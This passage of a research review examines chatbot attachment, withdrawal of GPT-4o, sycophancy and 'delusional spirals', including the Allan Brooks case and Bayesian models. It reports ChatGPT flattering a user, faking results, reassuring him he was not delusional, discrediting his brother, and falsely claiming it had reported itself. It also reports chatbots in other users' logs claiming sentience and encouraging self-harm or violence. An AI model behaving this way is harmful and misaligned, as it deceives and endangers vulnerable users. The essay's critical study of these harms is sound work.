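The researchers came closest to this at the end, when participants could leave at once or spend a little more of their time saying goodbye to the AI. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as among people who had talked to the AI only once. The two groups joined separate studies, so this comparison was not randomised. Goodbyes were also fairly common with the coldest version, and 16 per cent of the people who said goodbye to it felt more negative towards it afterwards,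 so some people were probably saying goodbye just to be polite.

Sadness at parting, engagement and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate level of friendliness, λ = 0.5, and people reacted less well to the most effusive version. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 commercial and freely available models, and estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as friendly as their own at λ = 0.28. Models had been getting friendlier each year, and if that continued, they would move towards the setting that produced the most attachment.

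A month of this had no detectable effect on people's health. The friendly and cold groups ended with the same emotional health (a combined score for depression, anxiety and well-being) and about the same social health (loneliness and contact with others). People who had discussed emotional matters had very slightly worse emotional health than those who had debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had talked to the AI only once, the emotional group was no different and the policy group was slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations took up time without doing direct harm, although this comparison isn't randomised either.

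The vector that changed the model's friendliness also changed its sycophancy. On a standard test, sycophancy rose from 37 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 89 per cent at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. People may therefore have grown attached to the chatbot partly because it agreed with them.

### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

OpenAI has twice removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, creating something like an experiment on losing access. On 7 August 2025 it replaced the model with GPT-5, and users protested so strongly that it brought GPT-4o back within days. One student told the company's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

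In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English #Keep4o posts from the first protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 per cent described relying on it for work, and 6 per cent did both. One user called it a partner in their creative business.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages that used the hashtag up to the end of March 2026. Posting peaked around the final retirement. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping the model. Of these, 37 per cent mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, 31 per cent the model's style, 29 per cent users' rights, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent replacement. Up to two reasons were counted for each post.

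The protests are good evidence that some people were attached to GPT-4o, but they can't reliably show how many. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief. When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement, it said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so that is still several hundred thousand people. Some of them tried to build their own versions before OpenAI retired it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

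This kind of distress has followed changes to more than one model. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 occasions when a company changed or shut down a chatbot that people used for companionship. Posts in the chatbots' Reddit communities immediately showed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal language. Several of these increases, including the one in suicidal language, were larger when users lost something that had sustained the relationship, such as romantic role-play or access to the chatbot itself.

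These results probably overstate how upsetting such changes usually are, because Do and colleagues included a change only if users had visibly objected to it or the chatbot had disappeared. Satisfied users also have little reason to post on the day of a change, so average anxiety in posts can rise even if the average user is no more anxious.

Part of the distress also seems to come from how the relationship ends. Lai found that posts complaining of lost choice were more likely to mention rights, and Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss if they were warned before an interaction with an AI ended. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, found that users who had ended the relationship themselves felt a greater sense of closure. People can therefore be furious at a company for taking a chatbot away without being dependent on it.

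### Friends and family

Chatbots might displace other people by taking up users' time, or by making other people's company less satisfying. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) looked mainly at satisfaction, using five studies with 3,075 people. They compared a version of GPT-4o that affirmed users' views with a neutral version whose replies went through a second pass to remove any validating language. The quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues had no such neutral version.

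Participants said they looked to people much more than to AI for understanding and reassurance. But when they discussed a problem of their own with one of the two chatbots, the sycophantic version received higher ratings for understanding and reassurance, though not for practical advice. In another of the studies, 592 people talked to one of the chatbots and then imagined discussing the same problem with someone they would normally confide in. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them, and were more inclined to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough.

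The longest of the five studies followed a representative sample of 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a control group had none. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among those who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. By the end, the sycophantic group was nearly as inclined to turn to the chatbot as to friends and family. This group also rated its satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

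These differences are small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The topics also made an effect more likely, because the researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. But the effects were no stronger in people with weak social ties, so they don't seem confined to isolated people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people judge their friends against the chatbot. Participants felt 0.56 points better understood by people than by the AI with the neutral version, but only 0.13 points better with the sycophantic version. This narrowing statistically accounted for about two-fifths of the fall in satisfaction.

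Participants in this trial felt increasingly understood by the AI over the three weeks, whether the chatbot was sycophantic or neutral, whereas those in the trial by Kirk and colleagues felt less understood over time. Different models or questions might explain this. Half of Kirk's participants were also arguing about policy, which seems unlikely to make people feel understood. Only one of the two trials therefore supports the claim that people go on wanting a chatbot even as they feel less understood by it.

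People with the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one. This is little evidence about whether chatbots displace social life, because both groups used a chatbot. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which 306 people temporarily gave up AI and a control group of 319 did not. Those who gave it up became less lonely and socialised more. This is stronger evidence of displacement than the correlation between heavy use and loneliness in the 2025 trial. But the participants knew they had given up AI, so they may have made a special effort to see friends or reported the improvement they expected.

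In the last of the five studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. Each trial conversation lasted only three exchanges. Kirk and colleagues found that people see a friendly chatbot more favourably at first than they do later, so some of these people might have chosen differently after a month.

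### Judging the news without help

People can also come to depend on a chatbot for a skill. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged whether news stories, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. In each of three sessions over four weeks, they judged four stories alone and then discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot that searched the web and argued for the correct answer. Finally, they judged new stories alone.

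People were on average 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot than before consulting it. But when they judged new stories straight afterwards, they were 15.3 points less accurate in week four than in the first session, almost entirely because they took more fake stories to be real.

MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the 15.3-point drop as a decline from "before the study started", which is not quite right, because the figure compares two tests that both came just after people had used the chatbot. The test at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting ability. Accuracy on that test fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could easily be due to chance. People did not learn to spot fakes, though it is much less certain that their ability declined.

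Even the larger figure is based on very little evidence. With four new stories per person, 15.3 points is about 0.6 of a story. Thirty-eight of the 105 people recruited dropped out or failed attention checks, and no control group did the same sessions without a chatbot. Participants may have tried less hard by the third session, or the last fakes may have been harder to spot. Tiredness from the conversations can't fully explain the result, since people had also just finished them when they took the first test, but it may have grown as the task became tedious.

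Rani and colleagues also sorted participants by their written comments, and classed 14 as having grown passive. One of them wrote that the chatbot had checked the sources, "so I was fairly passive in this process". The paper quotes the same person, in nearly the same words, as an example of people who had become more sceptical of the AI, so these groups add little evidence. Some evidence of dependence comes from another study they cite, in which doctors who had used an AI tool to find cancer became worse at finding it alone.

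Losing a skill matters most if the help might be missing or wrong when it is needed. A chatbot that was always available and better than its user at spotting fakes would leave her better informed than before, even if her own skill declined. But she would also lose the ability to notice the chatbot's mistakes, and participants in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments were already bad at that.

### Comfort, and doubts about addiction

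Many people who use chatbots for company say it helps them. Do and colleagues review experiments and surveys in which AI companions reduced loneliness under some conditions, and others in which chatbots seemed to ease anxiety, depression or suicidal thoughts. Wu cites interviews with 18 users of Replika, a companion app, who found the relationship rewarding and valued a listener that seemed accepting and did not judge them. People who got nothing out of Replika had probably stopped using it before they could be interviewed, but that isn't a good reason to dismiss what the remaining users say about their own loneliness.

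The relief may be real but brief. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendly versions put people in a slightly better mood than cold ones, by 2.5 points out of 100, and this benefit shrank over the month. The people who get relief may also be different from those who are harmed. In the deactivation experiment, giving up AI made participants less lonely on average, but this may not hold for people who have no friends to see instead.

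Kirk and colleagues borrowed the distinction between liking and wanting from addiction research, but they doubt that addiction is the right model. A larger dose of an addictive drug usually produces more dependence, whereas their participants resisted the friendliest chatbot. Severe addiction also means continuing despite harm, and a month with a friendly chatbot did no measurable harm to health. They think displacement may be a better description, as with heavy social media use, where the harm comes from what people stop doing. By that account, an evening with a chatbot does little harm if it replaces watching television and much more if it replaces time with a sister. But their participants came from the general population and had only short daily conversations, so the trial provides little evidence about vulnerable people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

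Displacement is also a fairer test of a user who is fond of a chatbot. Suppose a widower talks to one every evening and would grieve if it disappeared. He is attached to it, but it is hard to see what is wrong with that if he sleeps better and still calls his daughter. He would be dependent if he stopped answering her calls because the chatbot was easier to talk to. Either way, part of his happiness relies on a company that may discontinue the chatbot with two weeks' notice.

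## What happens in the conversations of people who became deluded?

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives outside Toronto, talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours in three weeks of May 2025, whereas people in the trials on attachment talked to a chatbot for a few minutes a day. Brooks came to believe he had invented a new mathematics that could break the world's codes. He later gave his entire chat history to the New York Times, whose account appears in DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

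### How Allan Brooks came to believe in his discovery

Brooks had used ChatGPT for a couple of years without trouble. He told Michigan Public (2026) that he asked it whether shepherd's pie would kill his dog and got weight-loss tips from it that he never followed. He also asked it for advice during his divorce, and came to trust it more and more.

On 6 May Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, then asked ChatGPT to explain the number. The conversation drifted to whether mathematics describes nature, and Brooks remarked that it seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world". ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, thought this was the point where ChatGPT's replies changed from accurate and straightforward to flattering. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that after 36 messages ChatGPT was telling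 Brooks he had put into words what leading thinkers were just starting to suspect. OpenAI had withdrawn its sycophantic update a week earlier, so that update can't explain the flattery.

Brooks then speculated that numbers might change over time, and ChatGPT called the idea revolutionary and named it "chronoarithmics". It proposed applying the theory to a puzzle about packing a knapsack, and then to cryptography. At first it wrote real computer programs for this, but when they made little progress it reported successes that had not happened. Brooks had not finished high school and could not tell the real results from the false ones. By 15 May he believed he could break the encryption that protects banks and governments, and was sending warnings that ChatGPT had drafted, including one to the US National Security Agency.

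He had doubts throughout, and asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of this was real. On the first night he asked if he sounded delusional, and it answered "Not even remotely crazy". A week later he asked whether it was stuck in a role-play that existed only inside their conversation, and it assured him it wasn't. When the experts he wrote to did not reply, ChatGPT told him his findings were too serious for them to answer, and that a security agency was probably watching him. When his brother said he seemed manic, it explained at length why his brother was mistaken and offered to help write a simpler version of the story for him. His best friend also encouraged him, replying "You might be onto something!" when shown a screenshot.

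Google's Gemini helped Brooks out of the delusion, but only the second time he consulted it. The first time, according to Milton, it replied that Brooks would be a modern Einstein if the theory worked. The second time, on 24 May, he described the discovery as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini replied that the chance of it being real was close to zero. Brooks spent half an hour pasting replies back and forth between Gemini and ChatGPT, until ChatGPT wrote that it had made everything up. It then wrote that it had reported itself to OpenAI's staff, which it had no means of doing.

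The New York Times attributes Gemini's scepticism to the fact that it saw the whole story at once instead of piece by piece. Its reporters tested this by giving Gemini and Anthropic's Claude short excerpts from the conversation to continue, and both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. But Gemini was presumably also new to the story when it was sceptical. Brooks thought his original questions were leading, so the wording probably mattered too.

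Clinicians disagree about whether Brooks was clinically deluded. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. The therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. A delusion persists despite contrary evidence, whereas Brooks kept asking for evidence and gave up his belief the day he got a clear argument against it. However, he had already discounted his brother's warning and more than a week of silence from experts.

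Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that the company had designed ChatGPT to be addictive, deceptive and sycophantic. OpenAI had not filed a defence when Milton's article appeared in March 2026, but the company called Brooks's experience "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and promised to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, ran OpenAI's classifiers on one of Brooks's conversations, which had more than 200 messages. They labelled 86 per cent of ChatGPT's messages as showing unwavering agreement with Brooks and 91 per cent as flattering him for being unique.

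### The chat logs of 19 people

Moore and colleagues looked for such features in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of these people came from a support group that Brooks helps run, and the press had written about some of them. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067.

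The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a message might contain. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, apply the codes to every message, with the three preceding messages as context. To check the model's labels, the researchers coded 560 messages themselves, with three people judging each one. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.613 among the people and 0.566 between the model and the majority of the people, which is moderate to substantial agreement.

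In this check, people confirmed 183 of the 299 labels the model applied and found only eight that it had missed, so the rates below are more likely to be too high than too low. Each rate is an average of the participants' individual rates, so that the one person who contributed 31 per cent of all the messages does not dominate the results.

| What the message contains | Share of messages | Model's labels that people confirmed | Kappa, model and people | Kappa, among people |
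|---|---|---|---|---|
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of users' | 8 of 12 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of chatbots' | 9 of 12 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbots' | 13 of 14 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Chatbot gives the user or the ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbots' | 4 of 13 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% of chatbots' | 15 of 18 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
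| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% of chatbots' | 3 of 9 | 0.36 | 0.74 |

The figure for claims of sentience is the most trustworthy of these. The figure for grand significance is much less trustworthy, because the researchers could hardly agree on which messages qualified. All the kappas, which measure this agreement, are rough estimates because only 20 messages were checked for each code.

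The published version of the paper also gives rates for broader categories, which Moore and colleagues summarise on their website. More than 70 per cent of chatbot messages were sycophantic, a category that includes any reply that restates or encourages what the user said, whether or not the user was right. More than 45 per cent of all messages, from users and chatbots together, showed signs of delusion. This is much higher than the 15.5 per cent of user messages that endorsed a delusion because the category includes messages that treat the chatbot as a person or discuss its "awakening".

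The study has no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how unusual these rates are. A chatbot helping someone plan a dinner may also restate what the person says and encourage them in most of its replies. The researchers also left out logs with no sign of delusion, so we can't tell from the study how often flattering conversations end harmlessly. Of the messages they could match to a model, 81 per cent involved GPT-4o. They had too little data to compare it with GPT-5, though the GPT-5 conversations also contained sycophancy and delusions.

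### A recurring pattern

Brooks's story resembles many of the others. Nine of the 19 logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved the belief that the AI was sentient. Three users felt that somebody was watching them.

The conversations share several patterns. The chatbot restates the user's idea, usually in grander language, praises it, and then inflates its importance. When one user wondered whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might stop it from being sentient, the chatbot called this a huge potential angle for AI research and philosophy. The chatbot also explains away contrary evidence. One user brought articles and the views of people they knew as evidence against AI sentience, but the chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.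 Often the chatbot also claims a special bond with the user, saying that it loves them or understands them as nobody else does.

This sequence summarises what tends to appear in these logs, but nobody has shown that conversations follow it in order. Moore and colleagues measured how often one kind of message followed another within a few messages, but did not test the order across whole conversations. Some of the moves are rare. The model labelled only 2.7 per cent of chatbot messages as dismissing counter-evidence, although 16 of the 19 users received at least five of them. A few such replies may be enough to keep a user going if they come when the user is about to give up. In other cases the bond is itself the delusion. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes Micky Small, a Los Angeles writer who went to the beach at sunset in April 2025 to meet another writer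 called Aven, who never came.

In interviews for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026), nine people who said they had been through such a spiral described a similar pattern. They had often started with practical tasks, then moved on to emotional support, role-play or intensive collaboration, and some came to treat the chatbot as an intellectual authority. Some contacted outsiders or pursued patents, as Brooks did, and some lost sleep or money. One participant, quoted on the researchers' poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, recalled that "The Tao was speaking directly to me". The interviews suggest that the chat logs match what people remember, but they are not independent confirmation, since many of the interviewees had also contributed logs.

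In Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’*, Jared Moore says that enthusiasm, warmth and dismissed counter-evidence can destabilise "a user who is primed for delusion". The logs can't show whether these users were primed, because they contain no clinical assessments. (It is a separate, mathematical question whether agreement alone could mislead someone who reasons perfectly well.)

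### Romance, sentience and long conversations

Fifteen of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot in at least five messages. All 19 expressed friendship or a similar bond. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same were 7.4 times the usual level, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times the usual level.

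Moore and colleagues also tested whether such messages go with longer conversations. For each code, they fitted this equation to the messages:

log(messages remaining) = a + b × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + c × (share of the conversation already over)

After a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after a message without it at the same relative point (e^b > 2). After a message in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest was more than 1.5 times as long as after a message without such a claim (e^b > 1.5).

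The equation can't show that romance keeps people talking. At any given relative point in a conversation, the number of messages remaining depends only on the total length. Halfway through, for example, 500 remain in a conversation of 1,000 messages and 50 in one of 100. So b mostly measures whether messages with the code occur in longer conversations. They would if romance prolonged conversations, but also if people became romantic only after hundreds of messages, or if something else, such as a lonely evening, led to both romance and a long conversation. The equation also pools different people, so one romantic and very talkative user can raise b even if her romantic conversations were no longer than her others. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that these topics could be either a cause or a result of heavy use, but they still recommend that general-purpose chatbots stop expressing romantic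 interest.

### Who leads whom

ChatGPT may only have echoed a belief that Brooks would have formed anyway. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same 19 people's logs to test whether the chatbots' messages help to predict what users write next. Its model estimates the odds that a message will endorse a delusion from all the earlier messages that did, each of which has less influence with every turn that passes.

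| Influence | Strength (log-odds) | Turns until it halves | Average influence over the logs (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

An influence of 0.69 on this scale doubles the odds. A user's delusional message therefore has a very large but very brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker and lasts longer. On average, though, by far the strongest influence is from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones. This makes sense, because each reply continues the conversation so far. Once ChatGPT had written that chronoarithmics was revolutionary, its next reply would have to do the same to be consistent.

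When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their model, it fitted the logs much worse. They take this as evidence of a feedback loop, in which each side strengthens the other's delusion. But the chatbot's messages could predict the user's without causing them. If a conversation turns to time travel, for example, the subject may lead both sides to write more delusional messages for a while. The labelling may also have created some of the pattern. The language model that labelled each message was also given the three before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot might have made it label the user's ambiguous answer as delusional too.

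Mehta and colleagues point out that an experiment would settle the matter but would be unethical, since it would mean trying to make people deluded. Their model also leaves out replies in which the chatbot refused or corrected the user, so we can't tell from it whether such replies would have helped.

### Replies to suicidal and violent statements

One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Two of the researchers read every message that the language model had labelled as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 82 in which they expressed thoughts of harming others. The published rates of each response are:

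| Chatbot's response | After suicidal or self-harm thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm (for self-harm, including referral to help) | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

A reply could count in more than one row. Replies in the first row aren't necessarily failures, because acknowledging the feelings behind such thoughts can be good practice. Replies in the third row are failures, and even a low rate of them is alarming.

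These percentages are unreliable, however. Only three users sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones, so the rates largely describe a handful of people. The researchers also checked the users' messages by hand but not all of the replies. The validation sample included ten messages that the language model had labelled as encouraging violence and ten it had labelled as discouraging violence, and people confirmed only three of the ten in each group.

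### Newer models in the same conversations

Most of these conversations were with GPT-4o, so the results may not apply to later models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 excerpts from 18 people's logs and had newer models write the next reply. All the models produced fewer delusional, sycophantic and relationship-affirming replies than the original logs contained, and fewer that facilitated harm. But every model still gave some replies of these kinds, and larger or newer models were not consistently better.

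Some of the apparent improvement comes from the way the test works. GPT-4o did much better than in the original logs when the researchers reran it on these excerpts. They had picked conversations that went badly, so a second attempt at the same reply would often be better. The rerun also lacked the notes from earlier conversations that ChatGPT may have had at the time. A fair test of progress would compare newer models with the rerun of GPT-4o rather than the original logs.

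A newer model, GPT-5.4, still gave more delusional replies and was less likely to discourage violence when it received more of the preceding conversation. The chatbot's own earlier messages did not fully explain this. But the excerpts were at most 20 messages long, fewer than Brooks exchanged with ChatGPT on the first day.

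## Could agreement alone lead a rational person to a false belief?

Agreement alone can lead a rational person to a false belief if she mistakes it for independent evidence. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between a chatbot and users who always draw the conclusion their evidence supports. With a sycophantic chatbot, up to half of these users became almost certain of something false. Chat logs like Allan Brooks's can't show whether the user was ill or reasoning badly. The simulated users were neither, so illness and bad reasoning can't explain their false beliefs.

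### The model

Each simulated conversation is about a single fact. The paper's example is whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are, but the user starts out undecided, at 50 per cent. Every round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up two pieces of evidence, such as one headline about a vaccine study and another about a child's reaction to a flu shot.
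3. The chatbot reports one of them.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds of danger = old odds × (chance of this report if vaccines are dangerous ÷ chance of it if they are safe)

In the simulations, a piece of evidence points towards danger 60 per cent of the time if vaccines are dangerous and 40 per cent if they are safe. An alarming report therefore multiplies the odds of danger by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and a reassuring one divides them by 1.5. After one alarming report, an undecided user is 60 per cent sure of danger, and after two, 69 per cent. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she becomes 99 per cent sure within 100 rounds. She needs twelve more alarming reports than reassuring ones to get there, since eleven more would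 leave her at 98.9 per cent.

An impartial chatbot picks one of its two pieces of evidence at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and may invent it. The researchers also tried a "factual" sycophant, which can choose what to report but can't make anything up. The sycophancy rate is the share of replies that are sycophantic, with the rest impartial. The chance of an alarming report follows from these rules:

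| Chatbot | If the user says vaccines are dangerous | If she says they are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% |
| Always sycophantic, truthful | 64% | 16% |
| Always sycophantic, free to invent | 100% | 0% |

The truthful sycophant has an alarming item to report 64 per cent of the time, because it can choose from two items and both are reassuring only 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6). None of these chatbots is set up to push the user towards a particular belief, and if she changes her mind, the sycophant will agree with her new view.

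### How true reports can mislead

Suppose the user is a fraction q sure that vaccines are dangerous, and her chatbot is always sycophantic but truthful. She voices the false view with probability q, so the chance that the next report is alarming is

0.64 × q + 0.16 × (1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q

An undecided user has a 40 per cent chance of getting an alarming report, the same as with an impartial chatbot, and on average she will move towards the truth. But the chance rises with her belief and reaches one half when q is about 0.71. Beyond that point she can expect more alarming reports than reassuring ones, and each alarming report makes her more likely to voice the false view again. A few alarming headlines early on are enough to bring her to that point. A calculation using the paper's settings shows about 15 per cent of users spiralling with this chatbot, compared with about 0.7 per cent with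 an impartial one.

Selective reporting does harm only when the user's belief affects what she says, and what she says affects the evidence she gets. If she tossed a coin to decide which opinion to state, the truthful sycophant would give her alarming reports 40 per cent of the time whatever she believed, and she would be as safe as with the impartial chatbot.

The loop weakens quickly when some of the evidence comes from elsewhere. If only half of the chatbot's replies are sycophantic, the tipping point rises from 71 to 92 per cent.

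### The simulations

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven sycophancy rates. They first paired a naive user, who assumes the chatbot is impartial, with a sycophantic chatbot that could invent evidence. Spirals were very rare when the chatbot was impartial, significantly more common at a sycophancy rate of 10 per cent, and occurred in half of conversations when every reply was sycophantic. Konigsberg (2026) rebuilt the model in *The Sycophancy Externality* and got similar results with conversations half as long. In that version, 44.5 per cent of naive users spiralled at a sycophancy rate of 80 per cent, and 50.6 per cent did at 100 per cent.

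At the maximum level of agreement, the chatbot passes on no information about vaccines, so users are as likely to end up certain of the truth as of the falsehood. By calculation, a user ends up on the side she named first about three times in four. Chandra and colleagues therefore exaggerate slightly when they say the outcome depends on the opinion the user states first. That opinion moves her to only 60 per cent confidence, and she may well voice the other view next.

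To separate the effect of sycophancy from that of false information, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that made up reports at random, regardless of what the user had said. It caused spirals too, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every rate above zero. When the sycophantic chatbot could report only true information, it caused fewer spirals but still caused some.

Finally, Chandra and colleagues simulated an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. She infers both the sycophancy rate and the facts about vaccines from the same replies. If the chatbot's reports keep matching what she has just said, she concludes that it is flattering her and gives its reports less weight. Far fewer informed users spiralled, and the share stayed under about 1.5 per cent in every condition. With the inventing sycophant, spirals were significantly more common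 than with an impartial chatbot at sycophancy rates from 10 to 50 per cent. At higher rates they became rarer, because heavy flattery is easy to spot. With the truthful sycophant, spirals kept rising with the rate. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because selected truths are harder to detect than inventions.

### Persuading someone who knows your strategy

A user who understands the chatbot's strategy can still be misled by it. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) describes a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor must report his findings truthfully, but he can choose how to investigate. His best choice is an investigation that always incriminates the guilty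 and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. It incriminates 60 per cent of all defendants, half of them guilty. The judge knows how the investigation was designed, but she convicts everyone it incriminates because each is as likely to be guilty as innocent.

The prosecutor can't make the judge think that defendants are guiltier on average than they are. The judge ends up 50 per cent sure of guilt in 60 per cent of cases and certain of innocence in the rest, which averages out at the 30 per cent she started with. This limit applies whenever a listener follows Bayes' rule. A persuader can only change how belief is spread across cases, and benefits if a modest belief is enough to make the listener act.

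The limit is much tighter when the listener has to be 99 per cent sure. If the judge demanded that much certainty, the prosecutor's best investigation would raise convictions only from 30 per cent to 30.3 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to the informed user. If she starts undecided and understands the chatbot accurately, her chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of the falsehood is at most one in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. The chance can be somewhat higher at a particular rate, so sycophancy can still raise the number of spirals.

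So the result for informed users is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Someone who is right to be 99 per cent sure will still be wrong about one time in a hundred, however honest her sources. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter at scale, quoting Sam Altman of OpenAI, who pointed out that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million people. But an impartial chatbot in their model would leave about seven million of a billion naive users sure of a falsehood. Only the extra spirals that sycophancy causes count against it, and there are few of them among informed users.

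The naive user is in much more danger because she starts out certain that the chatbot is impartial, which is false. She reasons perfectly from that premise and never questions it, even after a hundred rounds in which the evidence has matched her own opinions. Whether she is rational depends partly on the definition, but she is certainly not vigilant. Even Brooks, who kept asking whether his discovery was real, was more suspicious.

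### How much depends on the assumptions

Chandra and colleagues argue that if even an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, we should not be surprised that real people are. This is a reasonable inference about people's reasoning, but real people have protections that the simulated user lacks. Some are too stubborn to be swayed easily, and someone who ignored the chatbot altogether would never spiral, while most people can also ask somebody else.

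The simulated user hears about vaccines only from the chatbot. If she also got one impartial outside report for each reply from the truthful sycophant, her tipping point would again rise from 71 to 92 per cent. With two outside reports per reply, there would be no tipping point, and she could expect to move back towards the truth however sure she was of the falsehood. This assumes that she gives outside reports as much weight as the chatbot's replies. Brooks did have outside evidence, but ChatGPT explained away his brother's doubts and the experts' silence.

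*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) models a user's belief as changing continuously under two forces. One pulls her back towards her usual view. The other is feedback, whose strength is the chatbot's tendency to echo her multiplied by her fondness for flattery. Below a critical strength, an undecided user stays undecided, but above it she ends up firmly on one side or the other. Even then, strong enough evidence can bring her back. But in the model the chatbot supplies that evidence by searching the web, and if it picks sources that suit her, the evidence strengthens the feedback. The model is purely mathematical and uses no data from real users, so it doesn't show how strong the feedback is in practice.

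The results also depend on how people voice their opinions. When the simulated user half believes a view, she expresses it about half the time, whereas many people would just say which way they lean. If she always stated the view she thought more likely, her tipping point with the truthful sycophant would fall to 50 per cent, and by calculation about 26 per cent of users would spiral instead of 15. Chandra and colleagues say that their qualitative results do not depend strongly on the numbers they chose, which seems right, but the size of the risk depends on choices like this one.

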